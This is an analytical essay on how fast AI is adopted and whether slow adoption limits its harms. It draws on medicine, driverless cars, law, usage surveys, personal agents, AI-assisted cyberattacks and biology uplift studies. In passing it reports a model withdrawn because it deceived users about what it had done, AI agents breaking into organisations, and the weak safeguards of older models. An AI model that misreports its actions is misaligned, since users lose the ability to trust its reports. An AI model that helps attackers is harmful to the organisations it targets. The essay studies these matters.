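The list shows that old methods have lasted, but not that high-stakes prediction spread slowly. The paper itself says these uses have proliferated, and a simple formula can get the wrong person jailed just as a complex one can. Safety may not be the main reason the old methods lasted, either. If a complex model predicts a person's future little better than a regression, an agency has no reason to pay for one. The AI Futures Project objects that these systems are relics of the 2010s, when such predictions were among the few useful things AI could do. People now consult chatbots about the same kinds of decisions, and a list of official prediction tools would not include that use.

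Their example of a failed tool is also evidence both for and against the argument. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, developed a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor suspected an infection. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

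Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows why hospitals are right to adopt complex models slowly. But hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when University of Michigan researchers published these results in 2021. Hospitals could add it easily because they already had Epic's software, and caution slowed its adoption only after the failure became known.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better example of safety concerns slowing adoption. Google began developing them in 2009, but its sister company Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped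 funding Cruise's driverless taxi service the next year.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety caused Waymo's success and its rivals' failures. Four companies, including Tesla, are too few to establish this, and Waymo also had an early start and a rich parent company. But regulators did stop Cruise while it had fewer than 1,000 cars, whereas the first federal standards for ordinary cars came when Americans owned about 100 million vehicles.

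By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. They had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. That is good evidence about injuries, but Americans drive 127 million miles in about 20 minutes. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death before researchers could use the rule of three to conclude that it was safer than average. A single death would raise this to about 430 million miles.

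The AI Futures Project doubts that learning to drive has to be slow, since teenagers do it in a few months. Future AI systems might learn as much from each mile as people do, or more. This would shorten each round of improvement, but proving that a system is safe is a separate task. A teenager can get a licence after a short test partly because a bad driver endangers only the people near one car. A fault in driverless software could affect every car that runs it, so regulators have reason to ask for more evidence.

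Once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, further delay leads to more deaths. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises resistance to self-driving cars for this reason. If cars with half the average death rate did a tenth of American driving, about 1,800 fewer people would die each year. Opponents may have reasons other than safety, such as protecting drivers' jobs, so continued slow adoption does not show that regulators are still checking safety.

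### Doctors, patients and the Utah pilot

The law can slow AI in medicine the way it slows drugs. On October 5, 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that doctors review the system's decisions in three stages. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

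| Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

This is a staged release for a low-risk use. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that it will last one year. The numbers of patients are small by the standards of drug trials. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake would be only 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. After that, a doctor who checked 20 prescriptions a week would see such a mistake about once a year.

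The stages also depend on how many patients the AI has treated, regardless of how long that took. A popular online service might reach its 500th patient in days, before a slow side effect could appear in the first. Drug regulators try to catch slow side effects by asking companies to follow some patients for six months or a year. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the state is monitoring the pilot, so officials could still find such a problem before deciding what to allow next. Acne creams are also much less dangerous than many drugs.

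Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having a person approve every decision removes much of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer either starts approving everything or loses business to a less careful competitor. Utah avoids this by reducing the checks as the AI gains experience. But the timing of that reduction matters, and checking 500 patients can reveal only common mistakes.

Doctors can use a general chatbot without any such pilot. A sepsis tool requires a hospital to buy software, connect it to patients' records and train staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot in seconds and ask whether a treatment plan misses anything. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a doctor on its team says this matches his experience in the San Francisco area. The project therefore argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads,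 while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of this use is not very risky. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that turns dictated notes into text. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is sensible, because even an unreliable assistant can point out a possible error for the doctor to check. Doctors can also lose a malpractice case or their licence if they follow bad advice.

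The 76% and 12% figures probably differ because the surveys asked different questions, since a clinical decision can be as minor as checking a dose. Even 12% would be more than 100,000 American doctors. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion is safer than letting it decide, but the risk depends on how often tired or hurried doctors check its answer, which neither survey measured.

Malpractice law and professional rules also do little about patients who never see a doctor. The AI Futures Project quotes a popular Reddit post that calls ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor". Someone who asks a chatbot whether chest pain is serious is using AI in a high-stakes decision, even if no hospital has adopted it. If the person stays at home because of a wrong answer and dies, people may not connect the death to the chatbot. Without the chatbot, though, the person might have searched the web or ignored the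 pain, so chatbots could also save lives. Utah's doctors will have a record of each of the first 500 decisions, whereas nobody routinely compares chatbot conversations with what happened to the patients.

### Lawyers and people without one

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this did not make it ready to practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that such exams test knowledge more than the skills lawyers use at work. It is easy to check whether software has sorted requests by area of law correctly. Court filings are much harder to judge because good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating such work would change the profession most.

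Lawyers started using AI without waiting for those harder tests. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Other lawyers have since made the same mistake, although the risk was widely known and anyone can look up a case before citing it.

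An invented case is one of the easier errors to catch, because the opposing lawyer and the judge both have reason to look for it. Other legal errors can stay hidden for years. A person who writes a will with a chatbot may never learn that it is invalid, since the fault will matter only after they die. By then thousands of others may have used the same wording. Unlike a lawyer who makes this mistake, people who draft their own wills have no insurance against it and answer to no professional body.

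Some places ban AI systems from giving legal advice, which Kapoor and colleagues cite as another example of defending the status quo at the public's expense. Many people can't afford a lawyer, so the alternative to imperfect advice may be no advice. A ban on products sold as legal advisers also does little to stop people from asking a general chatbot, so they may end up using a tool that nobody designed or tested for legal advice.

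### Competition and caution

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition often leads companies to neglect safety. They cite the steamboat, meatpacking, mining and garment industries, where companies saved money by exposing workers or customers to danger. They think this practice ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of the harm.

Their examples show that regulation can work but can take a long time. Robert Fulton began a commercial steamboat service in 1807. Boilers exploded on many later boats, and Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 but no effective one until 1852. If AI companies compete as steamboat owners did, the period of slow adoption could end before safety rules are in place.

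Share trading shows that adoption can also be fast where mistakes are expensive. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, is thought to have contributed, and by then it made up more than half of American share trading. Narayanan and Kapoor use the crash as an example of successful correction, because regulators added automatic pauses in trading, the first of which they approved about five weeks later. The fast response limited the damage, but it came after this risky use of computers was already widespread.

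Companies can be careless with chatbots too. After an update in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and the AI Futures Project observes that millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect more caution from a hospital or an airline. They expect some AI uses to resemble transport, where a crash damages a company's reputation at once, and others to resemble social media.

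Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to countries. A government that lets companies use unsafe AI in hospitals or on roads mainly harms its own people, so it has little to gain from racing other countries to allow it. Countries did not race to build nuclear power as they raced to build nuclear weapons, and accidents turned many of them against it. The comparison is less reassuring if governments come to believe that adopting AI quickly will decide which country becomes richest or strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor found no sign of such a rush by April 2025. They accept that regulators could act too late if AI spread very quickly in high-stakes uses, and they treat the speed of adoption as something to keep measuring.

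### Could AI remove the delays itself?

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use AI to improve AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. These companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models, so few of the usual delays apply to them. If the loop produced systems far more capable than people, those systems could help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption by designing robots, reorganising companies or persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

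Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't overcome external obstacles merely by improving its own design. A model can't give itself a medical licence or access to a hospital's records by becoming more capable. But officials can grant both, and they may have more reason to if the model is more capable. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

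*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, objects more broadly that slow adoption by hospitals and courts reveals something about those institutions but little about the technology. Electricity gave people a new tool to act on the world, whereas AI can increasingly do the thinking as well. The post accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about diffusion. That is a large concession to the slow-adoption explanation, because people need time to adapt whether or not a technology resembles earlier ones. The objection matters more if AI can act without waiting for those institutions to adopt it.

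The two sides narrowed their disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. (*AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.) They agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to require long experience in the real world, while the AI Futures Project thinks automated research could produce it much sooner.

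The statement's signatories also thought that AI would probably be unable to make scientific discoveries independently by early 2029. An OpenAI model has already cast doubt on that prediction by disproving a central conjecture in geometry in 2026. But checking a proof doesn't involve patients, so progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about fields where researchers have to experiment on people.

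AI researchers still disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of one before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, puts it at around 20%. Even Erdil's estimate leaves a substantial chance that the normal-technology argument will stop applying within a few years. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past.

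AI researchers have expected a long gap between what machines can do and what people use them for. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. A shift of that size would not close the 69-year gap. The survey is a poor guide to the dates, however, because researchers have since seen several years of rapid progress.

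Some delays would remain even with very capable AI. A drug side effect that takes two years to develop can't appear in a one-year trial. AI might predict the side effect from the drug's chemistry, but someone would still have to check how reliable the prediction was. Other delays come from paperwork, staff shortages or rules that no longer serve a purpose, and AI could shorten those without making anyone less safe.

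Kapoor and colleagues want to make institutions faster while keeping them as a source of stability. For example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace part of drug testing. If simulations find the same harms sooner, patients would get new drugs earlier with the same protection. But the reform would also remove time in which doctors might have noticed slow or rare harms that the simulations missed.

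## How fast and how deeply people and firms use AI

According to one survey, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, in May 2026. But AI assisted with only about 6% of the hours Americans worked. AI has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did, though its spread across working hours is still at an early stage.

### How many people use AI

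Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans online in August and November 2024. The respondents came from a commercial panel, not a random sample, so the economists weighted the answers to match official figures on education, employment and other characteristics. They explained what generative AI is and named examples such as ChatGPT. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of it and counted as non-users. The others said whether they used it for their job and whether they used it outside work.

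The Pew Research Center found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year. The two figures are close even though Bick and colleagues used an online panel, which may attract people who like technology, while Pew sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access.

The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that about 40% of respondents used AI in late 2024, while the journal version reports 45%, so the estimates could easily be wrong by a few percentage points. The upward trend since then is clearer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share rose every quarter, from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026.

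This growth doesn't fit a simple S-shaped curve. A logistic curve that rises from 44.6% to 61.8% in 21 months takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90%. It would also put use at about 29% on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when use was close to zero. Use must have jumped in the first year or two and then slowed. Chatbots therefore had almost none of the long, flat start that the slow-adoption explanation relies on.

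ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users worldwide in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion users in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, as PPC Land reported. Many people use both products, so adding the two figures would count them twice. ChatGPT's growth has also slowed, from an eightfold increase in about two years to roughly 50% over the following year. OpenAI passed 1 billion users later than it had expected, according to CTV News.

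### AI, the PC and the internet

Bick and colleagues based their questions on an official survey that had covered computers since 1984 and the internet since 2001. The table shows their comparison, with later figures for AI from the same survey. The figures for work come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Dashes mark measures with no comparable data.

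| Measure | PC | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | IBM PC, 1981 | Commercial internet, 1995 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Early use | 20% after 3 years | 20% after 2 years | 45% after 2 years |
| Later use | 70% after 22 years | 60% after 7 years | 62% after 3½ years |
| Use at work | 25% after 3 years | – | 31% to 33% after 2 years |
| Use outside work | 5% after 3 years | – | 34% after 2 years |
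| Share of work hours | – | – | 6% after 3½ years |
| Initial cost to the user | Expensive machine | Modem and subscription | Free or a cheap subscription |

AI's lead over the PC is much larger outside work than at work. In the working paper, 27% of workers used AI for their jobs after two years, and Bick and colleagues concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The journal version has higher figures, and they concluded from those that AI had spread faster. The PC figure is probably a little too high, because the 1984 question covered any computer, including the mainframe terminals that many office workers used.

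The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. AI is the fastest of the three if all are timed from the same stage. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology's first mass-market product came out. If the PC's start date were 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, its 20% would be the figure for seven years after launch. Counting from 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, AI took seven years to reach 45%, while the internet reached 60% seven years after it opened to commercial traffic. But that compares AI's invention with the internet's commercial launch. The internet took 14 years to reach 20% if it is timed from 1983, the invention date WIPO uses.

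For safety, the date of ChatGPT's launch matters most for harms that people discover through use, because ordinary users could not find a chatbot's faults before they had one. The date of the transformer matters for what researchers could learn in the laboratory, and they had five years between it and the launch.

People have adopted AI quickly partly because it costs little to try. A family in 1984 had to spend a lot of money to find out whether a computer was useful, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Equal shares of users therefore don't mean that people value the two technologies equally, as Narayanan and Kapoor also point out. But a low price doesn't make AI safer. Wrong advice about a medicine is just as dangerous from a free chatbot as from an expensive one, and a free chatbot reaches more people.

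### Hours and days of use

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives several measures of depth from the later surveys. The table adds the two measures of breadth and compares the third quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026.

| Measure (United States) | 2024 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% | 39% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 36% |
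| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 38% |

AI-assisted hours are growing fastest, but at this pace they would take almost three years to double. Fewer than half of workers account for these hours, which make up 6.3% of all hours worked. If people who used AI in the past week work average hours, that is about 16% of their time, or more than six hours in a 40-hour week. All these figures depend on people's own estimates of their time.

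The polling company Gallup found an even larger difference between the growth of regular and occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 10% of US employees used AI at work every day and 45% used it at least a few times a year. A year later the shares were 16% and 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so daily use had grown by 60% and total use by 18%. Daily use was 44% in technology companies and 29% in finance, but no more than 17% in seven other industries.

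Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares several surveys, which don't agree on everything. It notes that one recent survey, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, found a fall in the use of AI at work. The Lab also reports that nearly 90% of AI users use it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of working-age adults, use it every day.

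AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, asked which ones they performed, and then asked the AI users which of those AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, according to Equitable Growth's summary. But for fewer than 3% of tasks did at least half of the people who performed them use AI, and the share didn't exceed 70% for any task. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that workers will keep extending AI to more tasks even if the number of users levels off.

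### People and firms

Firms seem to adopt AI much more slowly than people do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while 41% of workers used it for their jobs that November. Fortune reported that the Census figure had reached a quarter of firms by December 2026, and more than 60% in computing and publishing. But TechInformed reports that a survey of senior executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

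These figures can all be roughly right, because the Census share counts a café and a bank equally. A town might have one employer of 1,000 people and 99 shops that employ five each. If only the large employer uses AI, 1% of the town's firms have adopted it, but 67% of its workers have an employer that uses it.

The measured share of firms using AI also depends on the wording of the survey. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about using AI in "producing goods or services", but since then it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no before the change and yes afterwards. The share had already grown by 68% in the year before the change, so the new wording can't explain all of the growth.

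Employees can also use AI without telling anyone. Bick and colleagues suggest that surveys of firms miss much of this informal use. It adds to exposure just as approved use does, but the employer cannot test the tool or record mistakes.

AI has had the least effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, found that the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise jobs and workplaces, as electric motors had in factories. But a company can do harm with AI without earning anything from it, for example if its chatbot gives customers wrong information.

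Some companies use AI far more intensively than others. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of the company's business customers generated 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical customers in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. An average across firms would hide the companies whose heavy use is most likely to reveal new faults.

### From questions to delegated tasks

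An hour spent asking AI for ideas carries different risks from an hour of AI working alone. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks both kinds of use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that users handed over a complete task, with little further discussion, in 27% of chats in late 2024 and 39% in August 2025. Among businesses that connected Claude directly to their software, 77% of uses were mostly automated.

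The trend has been uneven. Anthropic (2026) found in February 2026 that collaborative use had risen slightly in chats, and that automated use had fallen sharply in data from businesses' own software. The mix of users and tasks was also changing, as programmers moved their work out of the chat window and more casual users joined. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to delegate whole tasks. They may have learned where AI fails, or they may have different jobs.

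How much people delegate to AI depends heavily on which product they use. Claude Code is an agent, a program that can carry out many steps without further instructions. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that users who wanted a blog post typically had 13 rounds of discussion in a chat but gave Claude Code a single prompt. Across all kinds of work, Claude Code users left more decisions to the AI than chat users did, and about two-thirds of the difference came from delegating more within the same tasks.

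Agents still had few users in early 2026. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, while OpenAI's agent Codex had about 2 million, according to OpenAI. Yet by June, Codex was producing 64% of the two products' combined output among OpenAI's business customers. That share exaggerates the importance of agents because they generate a lot of text while working through a long task, but the number of users understates it because one person can run several agents at once.

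Working hours are also a poor measure of agent use, because agents can keep working while their users sleep. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. An AI company is not a typical firm, but this shows that AI activity can grow far beyond the hours people work.

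Use also varies greatly between countries. Appel and colleagues found that Claude use per working-age person was 4.6 times the world average in Singapore and about a quarter of it in India. By February 2026, the 20 countries with the heaviest use had increased their share of use per person from 45% to 48%. Countries with low use might have time to learn from the others' mistakes. But low use does not mean equally low exposure, because users in these countries were more likely to delegate whole tasks, even after Appel and colleagues allowed for differences in what they used Claude for.

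### Agents with access to personal accounts

Personal agents let people who would never use a programming tool delegate tasks to AI. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (2026) describes dots, assistants that work around the clock on their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can look for a cheaper internet contract. It can also notice that a shop has cut the price of a television and request a refund once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords.

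OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026 for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI learn how people used it. Nine weeks later, OpenAI opened it to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers in early 2026, so the change probably gave tens of millions of people access in one day. Nine weeks is long enough to find out whether agents often book the wrong flight, but too short to find out whether they miss annual tasks such as renewing insurance.

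Meta's agent, Muse, is free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported. That is about one person in 40, although some may have tried it once and stopped. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which gives it a financial reason to encourage people to let Muse buy things.

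The number of people who have an agent would be a poor measure of exposure, because an agent that can read one calendar can do much less damage than one with access to email, passwords and a bank account. Requiring approval before each purchase limits the damage further if users read what they approve and the agent describes it honestly. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots launched with a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

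### Exposure to particular harms

Safety depends on exposure to a given harm. When the harm is bad advice to individuals, the number of people who use AI matters much more than the hours they spend using it. Asking a medical question takes a minute, so it hardly affects the share of time people spend with AI. Suppose that 1 in 100 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users asks about a dangerous symptom in a month, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who ask delays treatment because of the answer. That would be 12,000 people a month, even if none of them used AI at work.

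Such exposure can also be concentrated in time. In Anthropic's June report, the share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. Medical questions and requests for investment advice also became more common at weekends, when many doctors and financial advisers are not working. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, the share of conversations with questions about tax was eight times that of an average day in May. A fault in the answers could get into many tax returns before anyone noticed.

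How much harm AI could do by controlling important systems depends on how many organisations let it act in them, what it can do without approval, and how many people depend on each system. The number of chatbot users is almost irrelevant to this. None of these surveys measures those three things directly, but research on individual tasks gives some indirect evidence. Researchers predicted from the kind of work medical secretaries do that 61% would use AI, but only 16.8% did. Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents comply with rules. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm.

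Other figures fit it less well. Automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled as a share of business use of Claude between November 2025 and February 2026, although Anthropic does not report how much money was involved. Among people who run computer networks, 82% used AI, as did 85% of information security analysts. Most of them may only have asked it questions, but an administrator who installs AI-written settings without reading them gives AI some control over the network, even if the employer never decided to. Careful checking takes time, and Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

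## AI harms that do not depend on wide use

Slow adoption limits the harm AI does to its own users, since a chatbot can't mislead people who don't use it. It does much less to limit harm from criminals who attack other people with AI, or from AI agents that developers run inside their own companies. Hackers can use AI to steal a hospital's records even if nobody at the hospital uses AI, much as New York's overhead wires killed passers-by who had no electricity at home.

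| Harm | Examples | What it grows with | Effect of halving the number of ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| To users | Bad advice, emotional dependence | Number of users | Roughly halves it |
| From attackers | Cybercrime, biological weapons | Number and skill of attackers | Little or none |
| From developers' own use | Break-ins during tests | What developers run, and how well they contain it | None directly |

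Emotional dependence is one harm from which slow adoption protects users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. If ChatGPT had had a tenth as many users by then, the same rate would have meant 120,000 people, and OpenAI could have changed the product before the rest started using it.

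The risk from attackers depends on how many there are and how much AI helps each of them. Suppose *m* attackers each have an independent chance *q* of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*, which is 63% for 100 attackers with a 1% chance each. If better AI raises each attacker's chance to 3%, the total rises to 95%, even if nobody new starts using AI. Slow adoption would help if attackers were also slow to adopt AI, but criminals don't need approval from an employer or a regulator.

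Slow adoption could still reduce these risks indirectly. With fewer customers, AI companies would have less money to train stronger models, so attackers and developers would get those models later. But investors can pay for new models long before customers do.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, as Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were using AI agents with software that security teams had designed to test defences. Some victims had outages, and others lost control of their systems.

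The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks, however, had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency warned that a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Many organisations had apparently been safe only because attackers had too little time to search them all. Like the scarcity of bomb material, this limit protected people without anyone planning it, and AI is now removing it.

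A small number of attackers produced this rise. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. One group gave an agent very general instructions for attacking a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and the agent broke in within 90 minutes. Loui said that many attackers used older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. Dozens of groups are a negligible share of AI users, so a survey of adoption would not detect a doubling in their number.

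The size of the rise is uncertain. In September, attacks had not increased in line with the record number of software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), and in early November experts had still not observed a matching rise (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is compatible with the NCSC's later statement if AI-assisted attacks partly replaced manual ones, or if victims took weeks to report attacks.

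Attacks as a whole appear to have increased in Japan. The privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate, although experts only suspect that AI was involved in many of the cases. Some security companies have turned away clients because they can't keep up, while others dispute that there is a general shortage, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026).

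Good practice may not remain a sufficient defence, because an organisation that has fixed every known weakness is still exposed to an attacker whose AI can find new ones. On December 1 the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, even though the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. Solving the test does not show that the models could break into a defended company.

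### Attackers' limits and defenders' tools

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to worries about misuse by arguing that defenders can use AI too. A software company can use it to find flaws in its own code before criminals do, and an email provider can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Even with AI, attackers who break into a company still have to collect a ransom without being caught. Their AI agents are also easy to detect because they try so many things so quickly. The NCSC warned that detection might become harder if attackers start to use stealthier software.

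Attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, even when both have the same tools. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, pointed out that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender's AI often can't determine whether it has made a system safer. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a mistaken defensive step, such as a fix that cuts off a company's remote access, can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Martin reports that Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and that companies can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

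Caution about adopting AI protects a hospital from its own AI, but it also keeps the hospital from automating its defences as fast as criminals automate their attacks. The hospital may be right to be cautious and still be less safe as a result. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, because they treat such caution as a protection.

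Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds such fires. Cyberattacks might push organisations to replace old, insecure systems, leaving them better protected. This resembles Wildavsky's view that people become safer by learning from error. But organisations benefit only if they survive the first attacks, and a small clinic may not be able to afford to rebuild its systems.

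### Biological weapons

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon faces more physical obstacles than a hacker does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters.

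Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, and five of the 76 without it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped despite this result. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 40% of people with AI and 19% of those without it to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

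AI helped novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work requires practical skill that nobody can learn from text.

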